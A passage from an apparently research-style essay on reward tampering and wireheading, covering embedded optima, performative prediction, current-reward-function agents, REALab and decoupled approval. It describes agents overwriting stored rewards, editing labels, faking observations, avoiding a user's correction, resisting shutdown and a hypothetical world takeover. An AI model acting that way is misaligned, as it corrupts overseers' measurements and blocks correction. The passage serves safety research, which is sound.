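Gao's more surprising claim is that an embedded setting has no well-defined reward channel, so a policy can't have preferences about "reward" as such. It might have a preference about the number in a certain register, but that number is just one piece of the physical world. If somebody disconnected the register from the learning algorithm, this policy would go on setting it to a high number, although the algorithm would no longer favour policies that did so. A policy might instead prefer that the learning algorithm select it again, but that too is a preference about the world, not about reward. This follows the spirit of *Embedded Agency*, in which an embedded agent's environment isn't a function that takes the agent's action as input.

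Kumar and colleagues describe a concrete example of such a world, called REALab. It stores the reward as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the ground, and has no reward channel. To record a new reward, the simulator moves one block, the offset block, to the right distance from the original position of the other, the base block. To read the reward, it measures the current distance between the blocks. If the agent pushes the offset block, the reading is wrong until the simulator next records a reward. If the agent pushes the base block, every later reading is wrong by the same amount.

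Yet the reward in REALab has a definite value at every moment, because the designers specified how to read it. An engineer can do the same for a real computer by specifying a memory address and a time. C(W(M)) then has a value for every model, and the embedded optimum makes sense, whether or not any policy could be said to care about it. Gao is right that physics does not determine which address and time to specify. Suppose a model edits the training program to read the loss from a different address. Until then, the number at the old address was the number the program used. Now the two differ, and the best model for one may not be the best for the other.

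The stipulation about time also creates ties between models. In a reply to Gao, one commenter observes that selection happens only while the learning algorithm is running. A policy that overwrites the reward and then disconnects the algorithm therefore ties with one that overwrites the reward and leaves the algorithm connected. What a model does after the last reading doesn't affect C(W(M)).

### Two replies to Gao

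Another commenter objects that the argument can fail for model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of the world and the reward is specified in terms of that model. Hibbard formalized this idea with an agent that infers a model of its environment from experience and then uses the model to compute the value of an outcome. He compares the agent's values to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual condition and doesn't want to be deceived about it, even pleasantly.

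A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* applies the idea to a cleaning robot. If the robot loses points whenever its camera sees trash, it can avoid the penalty by breaking the camera. If it instead rates its plans by how much trash it predicts will remain, breaking the camera makes a plan worse, because the robot will then clean up less.

This is a good reason to build robots of the second kind, but it doesn't change the embedded optimum. The robot minimises predicted trash, whereas C(W(M)) is a number in memory. If engineers compare many robots by that number, one that overwrites it will still score lowest. There are also doubts about the design. Hibbard has to describe what the agent should value before it has learned its model, and hope that something in the model will match the description. He supports the approach with two examples but no general proof. A sceptic in the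 same discussion of the cleaning robot says that nothing prevents an agent's current values from favouring tampering. He suggests that an agent that took its values from GPT-3 might rate highly a plan to type a command that would make it feel amazingly good.

The other reply is that the optimal policies might not be computable. The optimiser is part of the world, so to find the best policy it would have to predict a world that contains itself. This could lead to an endless regress, or to something like the halting problem, where no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

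The objection counts against the assumption that an optimiser could calculate the best policy, but much less against the existence of such a policy. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the best embedded agent as the starting program, up to a certain length, that has the highest expected value when the environment itself runs it. There are finitely many programs within that length, so a best one exists. The definition only compares how well the programs do, so it doesn't require the agent to solve the problem of self-reference. The best program deals with self-reference to whatever extent is useful. For a simpler, self-modifying agent with limited time and memory, Orseau and Ring note that the definition is uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is a computable program.

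The same applies to neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, which is too many to search but still finite. If the engineer sets a time limit for programs that never stop, and readings of minus infinity don't make the average undefined, each setting has an expected reading, and at least one setting has the lowest. An overwriting routine can also be simple. If the model can write to the right address, the routine needs only that address and the number to put there, not a theory of the whole computer.

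### When honest prediction is still optimal

Suppose it always rains after a cloudy morning and never after a clear one. A forecaster that outputs 1 after cloudy mornings and 0 after clear ones has a loss of zero. If the scoring program can't store a lower number, overwriting the loss gains nothing, and the perfect forecaster is optimal under both definitions. Under the embedded definition, however, it ties with every model that forecasts badly and overwrites its loss with zero. A chess program that is certain to win is in the same position if its reward can't exceed 1.

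The mathematical loss of a softmax network is always above zero, but an honest model can reach a computed loss of exactly zero because 32-bit numbers have limited precision. With two possible answers, the computed loss rounds to zero once the network's internal score for the correct one is about 17 higher than for the other.

Tampering can also fail to serve the objective. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that values learning as much as possible about its environment. It could use the delusion box to write its own observations, but would learn nothing about the outside world from them. They argue that the optimal agent of this type won't use the box consistently, whereas an agent that values correct predictions will use it to make its observations easy to predict.

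Most often, no allowed model can tamper with the number that the engineer reads. The expected reading is then L(M) for every model, apart from rounding and hardware faults, and the best model is the one that forecasts 0.8 and 0.3. The digit classifier is presumably like this. But the result depends on which models are allowed, because enlarging the set can never raise the lowest expected reading and may lower it. An honest model may be the best of all the small networks, but no longer the best once the set includes a network that can write to the right part of memory. Uesato and colleagues distinguish a system's incentive to tamper from its capability to do so, and they warn that an incentive with no effect on today's systems may lead more capable ones to tamper.

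## Definitions between the two

The Cartesian and embedded definitions differ both in what the model can affect and in whether the loss is the distance from the label or the number stored in memory. Other definitions combine these features differently, and some of them have optimal models that neither forecast honestly nor overwrite the stored number.

A definition between the Cartesian and embedded ones must specify what the model can influence, which quantity is being optimized, and over what period. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, show how these choices interact. They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the outside world, and partially embedded if they also affect things like its reward signal, its observations or the code that computes them. But an agent may have no reason to change something it can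 affect. Altering its observations can increase its reward if a program computes the reward from them, but not if the reward depends directly on the state of the world.

Majha and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where a blue tile gave the agent a way to tamper. In one version, stepping on the tile set the reward to JavaScript's largest safe integer, roughly 10^16. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it.

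The period matters only if what the model does now can affect a later question. If the questions and labels are the same whatever the model does, a model with the lowest expected loss on each question also has the lowest total expected loss.

| What the model can affect besides its output | What counts | Over what period | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Distance from output to label | Either | Give the true probabilities |
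| The stored loss | The stored loss | Either | Overwrite it and output anything |
| The stored loss and the label | Distance from output to the label as it ends up | Each question | Fix the label and predict it |
| Which questions come later | Distance from output to label | Each question | Give the true probabilities |
| Which questions come later | Distance from output to label | All questions together | Accept a worse answer now to get easier questions |
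| The events it predicts | Distance from output to the events that follow | One deployment | Make events more predictable, even at some cost in accuracy |
| The scoring function | What the original function makes of the results | The whole future | Do the task by the original standard |

### When the label can change

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, distinguishes the computed loss from the actual loss, which is the distance between a model's output and the training label. A model that tried to minimise the computed loss would hack the grader if it got the chance. Dai first suggested that a model trying to minimise the actual loss would not do this, then noticed that such a model could reduce the distance by changing the label. To prevent that, the model would have to minimise the actual loss while pretending that it had no influence on the label. Dai thought this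 a rather unnatural agent for training to produce.

Dai described goals that a trained model might have, but each also defines an optimum. The goal that involves pretending gives the Cartesian optimum, and minimising the computed loss gives the embedded one. If y_M is the label's value after model M has run, the optimum for the actual loss is the lowest expected value of ℓ(M(x), y_M).

Suppose the rain forecaster can edit both the stored loss and the weather records, and the records supply the labels.

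| Forecast if cloudy | Forecast if clear | What else running the model does | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Nothing | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Sets the stored loss to zero | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Records rain every day | 0.714 |
| 1 | 1 | Records rain every day | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Records rain every day | Infinite |

Overwriting the stored loss doesn't help under this definition, just as it doesn't under the Cartesian one. Editing the records helps only if the forecasts match the edits. A model that records rain every day but still forecasts 0.8 and 0.3 does worse than one that keeps accurate records. If it forecasts certain rain instead, its forecasts are correct according to the records, whereas under the embedded definition any constant forecast would do once the stored loss had been overwritten.

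A model could also reach zero loss by recording rain after every cloudy morning and dry weather after every clear one, and forecasting 1 and 0 respectively, so the constant isn't the only optimum. When editing is unreliable, this policy is better than making the same edit every day. Suppose an edit succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the true weather in the records. If the model tries to record rain every day, the chance of a record of rain is 0.9 after cloudy mornings and 0.65 after clear ones. Forecasting those chances is optimal and gives a loss of 0.486. If the model instead tries to record dry weather after clear mornings, the chance of a record of rain after them falls to 0.15 and the loss to 0.374. The best policy with unreliable edits is to push each record towards the weather that is already more likely, which still requires observing whether the morning is cloudy.

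All this depends on what counts as "the label". If the label is an entry in a file, the model can change it by editing the file, but if it is the weather itself, the model would have to change the weather. Dai makes the same point about a trained model, for which what counts as changing the label depends on how its own goal defines the label.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which programs its delusion box to output a predictable sequence, is in a similar position. At each step it chooses an action and a program for the box. The program transforms the observation from the outside world, and the agent receives the result. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation and 0 for each wrong one, so it could score lower if its observations were not transformed.

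Ring and Orseau also explain how the agent comes to believe in the box. The agent starts with a prior probability for every possible environment, and each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If its environment has prior probability ρ, the agent therefore makes about −log₂ ρ errors in learning to predict it. The environments that contain a box are together more probable than the single true one, so the agent learns that there is a box before it learns how the rest of the world works. If the two probabilities were 1/8 and 1/2^1000, for example, the agent would make about three errors in learning that there is a box and about a thousand in learning to predict its whole environment.

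They call this an argument, not a theorem. The predictable sequence needn't be constant, although a constant is the simplest one, and the predictions must still match the observations, as in the rain example. Their reinforcement-learning agent only needs the box to set its reward to 1, so its other observations can still carry information about the world. The prediction-seeking agent must replace everything it sees, so it gets no information about the world. That becomes dangerous if the world can alter the agent's code, because the information it would need to protect itself also brings prediction errors.

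### Each question or all of them

Suppose now that a forecaster can't alter the labels or scores, but its answer can affect which question comes next. For example, the weather office sends the forecaster to a desert station for a day whenever the forecaster gives at least a 99% chance of rain. It never rains in the desert, so a forecast of 0 there has no loss.

On a cloudy morning, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.500, and a forecast of 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.929. If each question counts separately, 0.8 is optimal. If the total over two days counts, the honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.500 today and 0.556 tomorrow, or 1.056 in total, while the one that says 0.99 has 0.929 today and none tomorrow. The false forecast is then optimal, even though the forecaster has changed no label or score. On a clear morning, forecasting 0.99 would raise the expected loss that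 day by about 2.6 nats, far more than an easy day saves.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that if the definition of total loss includes every channel through which a model can act, the model's best strategy is to take over the world. It can then supply itself with inputs whose correct outputs are already known, so that its loss from then on is zero.

In reply, Finnveden imagines researchers testing GPT-3 on text with known correct answers and reading what it writes. He supposes that some string of words would drive them mad and make them hand over control of the world. If the optimum is defined as predicting as many words correctly as possible, or as having the lowest total loss over the whole history of the world, the optimal model plausibly writes that string. Finnveden prefers to define optimal performance as correctly predicting every word the model is asked to predict. Under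 this definition, a model that wrote the string wouldn't be optimal, because its predictions would be wrong unless the string happened to be the correct continuation.

This definition constrains only the official output. A model that predicted every word correctly and took over the world through a side channel would still be optimal, unless the definition excludes side channels. The definition also doesn't determine how a model chooses between equally good answers. Under log loss, each question has only one best forecast. But if answers are scored only as right or wrong, and two words are tied as the most likely to come next, the model could choose between them based on their consequences.

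When a model can affect how many questions it is asked, it can lower its total log loss on yes-or-no events by being asked fewer, because that loss is never negative. A forecaster that gets itself switched off after one morning has a total of about 0.5 or 0.6, and no honest forecaster that works for a year can get a total that low. If the model is scored on its average loss per question, it should look for easy questions. If it is scored on the number of correct answers, it should look for as many easy questions as possible.

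A reward is still a loss with the sign changed, but adding a constant can now change the optimum. Scoring each answer as 1 minus its loss preserves the ranking when the number of questions is fixed, but when the number can vary, the extra 1 per question can make it better to keep answering than to stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on this feature of positive rewards when it considers a reinforcement learner that maximises its rewards from now to the end of time and can write to the memory location that holds them. The learner's best policy includes preventing people from switching it off, because being switched off would end the rewards.

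Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over many steps, and Finnveden accepts that a robot trained that way would have an incentive to control its future challenges. He thinks a definition of optimal behaviour for such a robot should take this incentive into account. For a model trained only to predict, he thinks loss on each question is closer to what training selects for, which is a claim about training rather than about the definitions.

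### When predictions change what they predict

A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change traffic, and stock price forecasts change trading. The model's official output causes these effects, without any side channel.

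The fixed distribution P in the Cartesian definition then has to become P_M, the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using model M. Write L(M; P) for the expected loss of M on data from P. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of best model:

- M is performatively optimal if L(M; P_M) ≤ L(N; P_N) for every allowed model N.
- M is performatively stable if L(M; P_M) ≤ L(N; P_M) for every allowed model N.

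The inequalities differ in one letter. Performative optimality compares M with what would have happened if people had used N instead, whereas performative stability compares M and N on the data that M brought about. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual comparison.

Their numerical example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast and on an input x, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θx, where θ is the only number it can adjust. The true probability of heads is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ is the effect of the input and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

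With the forecast's influence included, the expected loss works out as 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), the performative optimum. For a stable model, the forecast must equal the true probability that it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is +1, the results are:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True probability of heads | Expected loss |
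|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts the coin's chance of heads exactly. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points but still has a lower loss, because overstating it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

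Ordinary retraining finds the stable model in this example. If engineers start with θ = 0, collect data, fit the best model to the data, deploy it and repeat, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the distribution those models induce.

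Using a strictly proper loss function, such as log loss or squared loss, isn't enough to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Such functions reward honest probabilities when the forecast doesn't affect the event. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which another forecast has a better expected score. They also show that if the effect of forecasts on events is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, the best forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, setting aside forecasts of complete certainty.

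They illustrate self-fulfilling forecasts with a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if they think a run is likely, so a forecast p leads to a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, the true chance of a run equals the forecast, f(p) = p, so all three are performatively stable. Under log loss, 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.325, because a forecaster is as sure of no run at 10% as of a run at 90%. Neither is optimal. Among low forecasts, the smallest loss is about 0.301, at 5.5%, where the true chance is 8.6%. The smallest loss on the whole curve is about 0.252, at roughly 97%, so the performatively optimal newspaper AI announces a bank run and thereby makes one 94% likely.

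Stability removes the reward for causing a run, but it doesn't make the AI prefer the outcome in which the bank survives. If the newspaper kept replacing each forecast with the probability that the forecast produced, a starting forecast of 50% would drift down to 10% and one of 65% up to 90%. For events with two outcomes, where the forecast has limited influence on the event, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast as close as they like to a self-fulfilling one. They prove that this can't work in general for three or more outcomes.

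The same definitions can describe a model that edits its labels, if P_M includes the effects of running the model as well as the effects of its forecasts. The forecaster that records rain every day and forecasts rain with certainty is then performatively optimal. It is also performatively stable, because no other forecasts do better on the records it has produced. The honest forecaster is stable too. Stability therefore doesn't rule out tampering with labels, but unlike optimality, it doesn't rank the tamperer above the honest model.

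### Judging plans by the original function

An agent may be able to rewrite its own scoring function and still have no reason to do so. A reinforcement learner, in theory, ranks possible futures by the rewards it would receive in them. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should instead apply a utility function, which gives higher numbers to better results, to the whole history of actions and observations it expects. He called this observation-utility maximisation. Such an agent can predict that rewiring its reward signal would produce a large number, but that number has no value to the agent unless its utility function assigns it some. Abram Demski considers this the solution to the easy part of the wireheading problem. The hard part is that an agent that has to learn its utility function from people might manipulate them.

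*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* works out the case in which the function itself can change. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the setting of the reward function at that time, so that the agent receives R(S_t; Θ_t). A standard agent at time k maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, the agent maximises

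R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

It judges every future state by its current function. Changing the function later can't alter Θ_k, so the change helps only if it leads to states that are better under the current function.

The paper's example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the function starts out the wrong way round, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects it. Two other squares let the agent flip the value of rocks or diamonds itself. Suppose that one diamond and two rocks can reach the goal. The possible plans then have these scores for each time step once everything is in place:

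| Plan | By the function as it ends up | By the starting function | By the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Make diamonds worth +1 and collect everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Let the user correct the function and collect the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The standard agent changes the function and collects everything. An agent that uses its current function would lose a point by doing this, because the diamond counts against it under that function. It instead avoids the user and collects the rocks. This agent doesn't tamper with the function's values, but it pursues the wrong task and resists correction.

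That agent considers how a new function would change its later behaviour. The paper also describes an agent that ignores this and plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal whatever happened to the function. This second agent has no reason to protect or change the function. It doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, and it collects the diamond after the user has corrected the function. Which agent the designers choose depends on whether they worry more about the function changing by accident or about being unable to change it themselves.

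An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), draws a different conclusion from the same distinction. It considers a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The paper concludes that the ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent both anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by its future function will type the command, while one that doesn't anticipate the effects is indifferent to typing it. This indifference is a problem when the agent might damage itself, but it helps when people want to correct a badly chosen function.

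Their theorem also deals with ties, which matter for any definition based on optimal models. Hibbard had proved that an agent of this kind has an optimal policy that never modifies its utility function, but his result allowed for other optimal policies that do. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for an agent that meets both conditions leaves the agent's behaviour essentially unmodified.

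Current-reward-function optimisation has a counterpart for loss functions, which applies the engineers' original scoring function to the forecasts and the weather in W(M), the course of events that follows from running M. Under this definition, the forecaster that overwrites the stored loss and always forecasts 0.55 has a loss of 0.688, while the honest one has a loss of 0.556. Both are programs on a physical computer, and the first can overwrite its memory, so being embedded doesn't by itself make overwriting optimal. Overwriting becomes optimal when the definition is based on the reading, as it is for Gao's policies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls reward tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that maximises the reward it receives.

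In practice, an engineer who compares finished models has to read their loss from somewhere, and a capable tamperer could change that reading too. A planning agent can apply the original function to its own predictions without waiting for a reading, but someone has to build or train an agent that plans this way.

### What the original function leaves open

The results for current-reward-function agents in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* depend on three assumptions about the reward function. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes to the function, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something useful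 from the user's reaction. Finally, the function must score the state of the world and not its own future settings, since rewarding high settings would give the agent a reason to raise them.

The paper's models also assume time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, Emmy, has no such channels. The agents in the paper's models are embedded in the limited sense that they can affect their own reward function.

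Even when all the assumptions hold, an agent can leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, which covers four squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. Judging this plan by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function counts the fake diamonds as real.

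One remedy in the paper is to let the reward depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent for taking one step up, walking to the right and stopping. But anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy directly.

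Rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposed, is more practical. A picture on the lens doesn't increase the reward if the agent knows it put the picture there. But the function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and their format may change. One version of the agent's world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function designed for the first format would reward the opposite of what it should. Majha and colleagues add that if the beliefs are stored in memory, a sufficiently sophisticated agent might edit them to whatever earns the most reward.

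The weather records are an input of this kind. If the original function compares a forecast with an entry in a file, an agent that judges its plans by that function has a reason to edit the file and then forecast what it wrote there, though it has no reason to overwrite the score.

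## Which optimum training selects for

The definitions so far rank finished models, but they don't determine which model training produces, because a training program never compares all the allowed models. It starts from one set of weights and repeatedly changes them by a fixed rule. A model that overwrites its own score may have the lowest possible recorded loss, yet the rule may never move the weights towards it.

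### Two update rules

In supervised learning, where the data come with labels, each step of gradient descent makes the change

θ ← θ − α ∇ℓ(M(x), y).

Here θ is the weights, α is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The program computes this gradient by treating the label as a constant and the scoring code as a fixed formula, so the gradient omits any effect an output has on the label by a route outside the program, such as an edited file or a person's reaction.

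The coin whose bias depends on the forecast gives a case where the omission matters. Write q for the forecast of heads and p for the true probability of heads. When the model's one weight changes, the expected loss L changes by two routes:

dL/dθ = (∂L/∂q)(dq/dθ) + (∂L/∂p)(dp/dθ).

Gradient descent uses only the first term. With the earlier numbers, the forecast and the true probability are both 0.75 when θ is 0.25. The first term is then zero and the second is −0.1, so a larger θ would lower the loss. Gradient descent still stops there, at the performatively stable model rather than the performatively optimal one.

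Reinforcement learning often uses a different kind of rule. The policy gives each action a in a situation s a probability π(a | s), and the program samples an action and reads a reward r̃. The simplest policy-gradient rule, REINFORCE, then makes the change

θ ← θ + α r̃ ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient of log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, and the rule moves further in that direction when the reading is higher. It doesn't differentiate the reward, so it needs no formula for how the action produced it. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the update is

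Σ π(a | s) r̃(a) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) r̃(a),

which is the gradient of the expected reading. An action that raised the reading by doing the task and one that raised it by moving a wire count alike. This rule pushes towards the embedded optimum.

But it can only do so after the policy has tried the action. Suppose working yields a reading of 0.5 and tampering yields 1, and a single weight sets the probability p of tampering through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. The expected change in that weight is α × p(1 − p) × 0.5. At p = 0.5 this is 0.125α, but at p = one in a million it is 0.0000005α. Even that average is misleading, because a run of 10,000 actions has only about a 1% chance of including any tampering. In the other 99% of runs, the rule gets no information that tampering yields a higher reading.

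An engineer could train the rain forecaster by either rule on the same log loss. Under the supervised rule, a forecaster that happened to edit the weather records would learn to predict the edited records, but training would not make it more likely to edit them. With a policy gradient, each edit that lowered the loss would make further edits more likely, provided that the reward was minus the stored loss and the forecaster could sample edits as actions.

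### A wrong answer that brings easy questions

Finnveden defends his view that a predictor's optimum should concern each question separately with a thought experiment. In it, a network in supervised training gets a small penalty whenever it predicts label X, but the training program then gives it ten easy questions. The total loss would be lower if the network predicted X. Finnveden thinks the network will still learn to avoid X, because each time it predicts X, the update makes it less likely to do so again.

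The same applies to the desert station in the earlier forecasting example, where a false forecast of 0.99 on a cloudy morning lowered the two-day total loss by leading to an easy day in the desert. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the network's internal score is the forecast minus the true probability. On the cloudy morning this is 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, so the update lowers the forecast. In the desert the forecast is already right, so the gradient is zero. Neither update includes the false forecast's effect on the next day's loss, so the forecast gradually returns to 0.8.

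Finnveden allows that, in the short run, a network that predicts X might last a little longer than expected, because easy questions produce small gradients and so change it more slowly. He also considers the reverse case, where a label Y is correct but leads to ten hard questions. He doesn't expect the network to learn to avoid Y, but he isn't sure whether training would settle on Y or never settle.

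Shah was inclined to agree about plain gradient descent, but warned that the set-up breaks the usual assumptions of machine learning and that he could easily be wrong. He expected the opposite result if an outer loop surrounds the gradient descent. In a common outer loop, engineers train several versions of a model with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent doesn't adjust, and keep the version with the best score. Choosing by score favours a version that scored well by arranging easy questions.

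### Selection by an outer loop

The paper Shah had in mind appears to be *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which is about learners that change the data they will later receive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. They built two very simple tests in which an incentive is present and checked which algorithms reveal it.

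In the supervised test, the model predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is 0. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. A false prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss at the next step, so it lowers the total expected loss if that variance is above 0.25.

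The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE to train the agent to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should defect, and defecting counts as a pass.

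Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Population-based training adds an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly alters every learner's hyperparameters. With this outer loop and large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the reward were unchanged. Shorter intervals also raised the failure rate, since they give the outer loop more chances to select.

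A longer time horizon explains part of this. When the researchers instead used REINFORCE as the outer loop, on the total reward of the last several steps, it also produced cooperation, but only with intervals longer than one step. Population-based training produced it even with an interval of one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation between past and present behavior. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is currently getting the benefit.

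An algorithm with no outer loop can make the same mistake. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperating can appear better. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning agents with no concern for future rewards ended up cooperating most of the time. These runs began with one invented memory of a bad defection and a cooperative first state. Without this contrived start, the agents always learned to defect.

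A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its sacrifice. The swapping brought most results close to those of ordinary training, though with ten learners and an interval of one, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed when context swapping was used.

The third experiment used a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training that selected for accurate click predictions made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and the users' interests change faster. This training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were over 60% accurate,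 which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users. Context swapping didn't help here.

Krueger and colleagues call this environment extremely crude, and they built the feedback effects into it. But the tests refute any general claim that training on a short-sighted loss selects short-sighted models. They also support Shah's reservation, since the outcome depended on the interval and the population size. A company that picks one of a dozen trained models by its score on live users is running this kind of outer loop, though usually with far fewer rounds of selection.

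### Three agents and two blocks

None of the learners in those experiments could alter the record of its own score. A learner can do so in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback in movable blocks. Kumar and colleagues built REALab without the secure feedback assumption. They thought the assumption was reasonable for most uses of reinforcement learning in 2020, because a computer game keeps its reward outside the game and a robot usually works well away from the machine that calculates its reward. But they expected the assumption to fail more often as agents came to learn from people they also talk to.

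In the reported task, an agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Three kinds of agent attempted the task, each with different information stored in the blocks.

The reward learner received the change in its score. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and moved them, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than any apple could.

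A network already trained on the task gave the value-advice learner an estimate of how good each action was for the rest of the episode, and the learner tried to maximize that estimate at each step separately. It collected apples as intended while the blocks were far away. When its route took it next to a block, it picked the block up and carried it. It did not walk across the room to reach a block, because that would have meant choosing actions with lower estimates along the way.

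The imitation learner was trained to predict the action a skilled demonstrator would take. It collected apples somewhat less well than the demonstrator and left the blocks alone. It could have made its task trivial by fixing the blocks so that the "demonstrated" action was always the same, and predicting that action. This is the embedded counterpart of recording rain every day and forecasting rain. Kumar and colleagues weren't sure whether theory predicts tampering here, but the supervised update rule may explain why the learner didn't tamper. The update treats the demonstrated action as a constant, so it gives no credit to the movements that would have changed that action.

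The comparison is better evidence about update rules than about how often agents tamper. The agents could solve the task without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents never explored enough to discover that they could move the blocks. The researchers had to adjust the distance before any agents tampered. REALab also doesn't let agents edit their own code.

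### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues, a team that overlaps with REALab's, looked for an algorithm that would learn the task even when tampering was easy. They started with an agent that maximises a supervisor's approval of each action separately, where the supervisor judges how good the action is, including its long-term consequences. This agent has no incentive to walk to the blocks, but it still has an incentive to grab one within reach.

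Their change is to separate the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor judges. At each step the algorithm

1. samples an action a from the policy, and the agent carries it out;
2. samples a second action k, the query, independently from the same policy;
3. reads the supervisor's approval of k, which a may have corrupted;
4. updates the policy using the gradient of log π(k | s), so that only the query becomes more or less likely.

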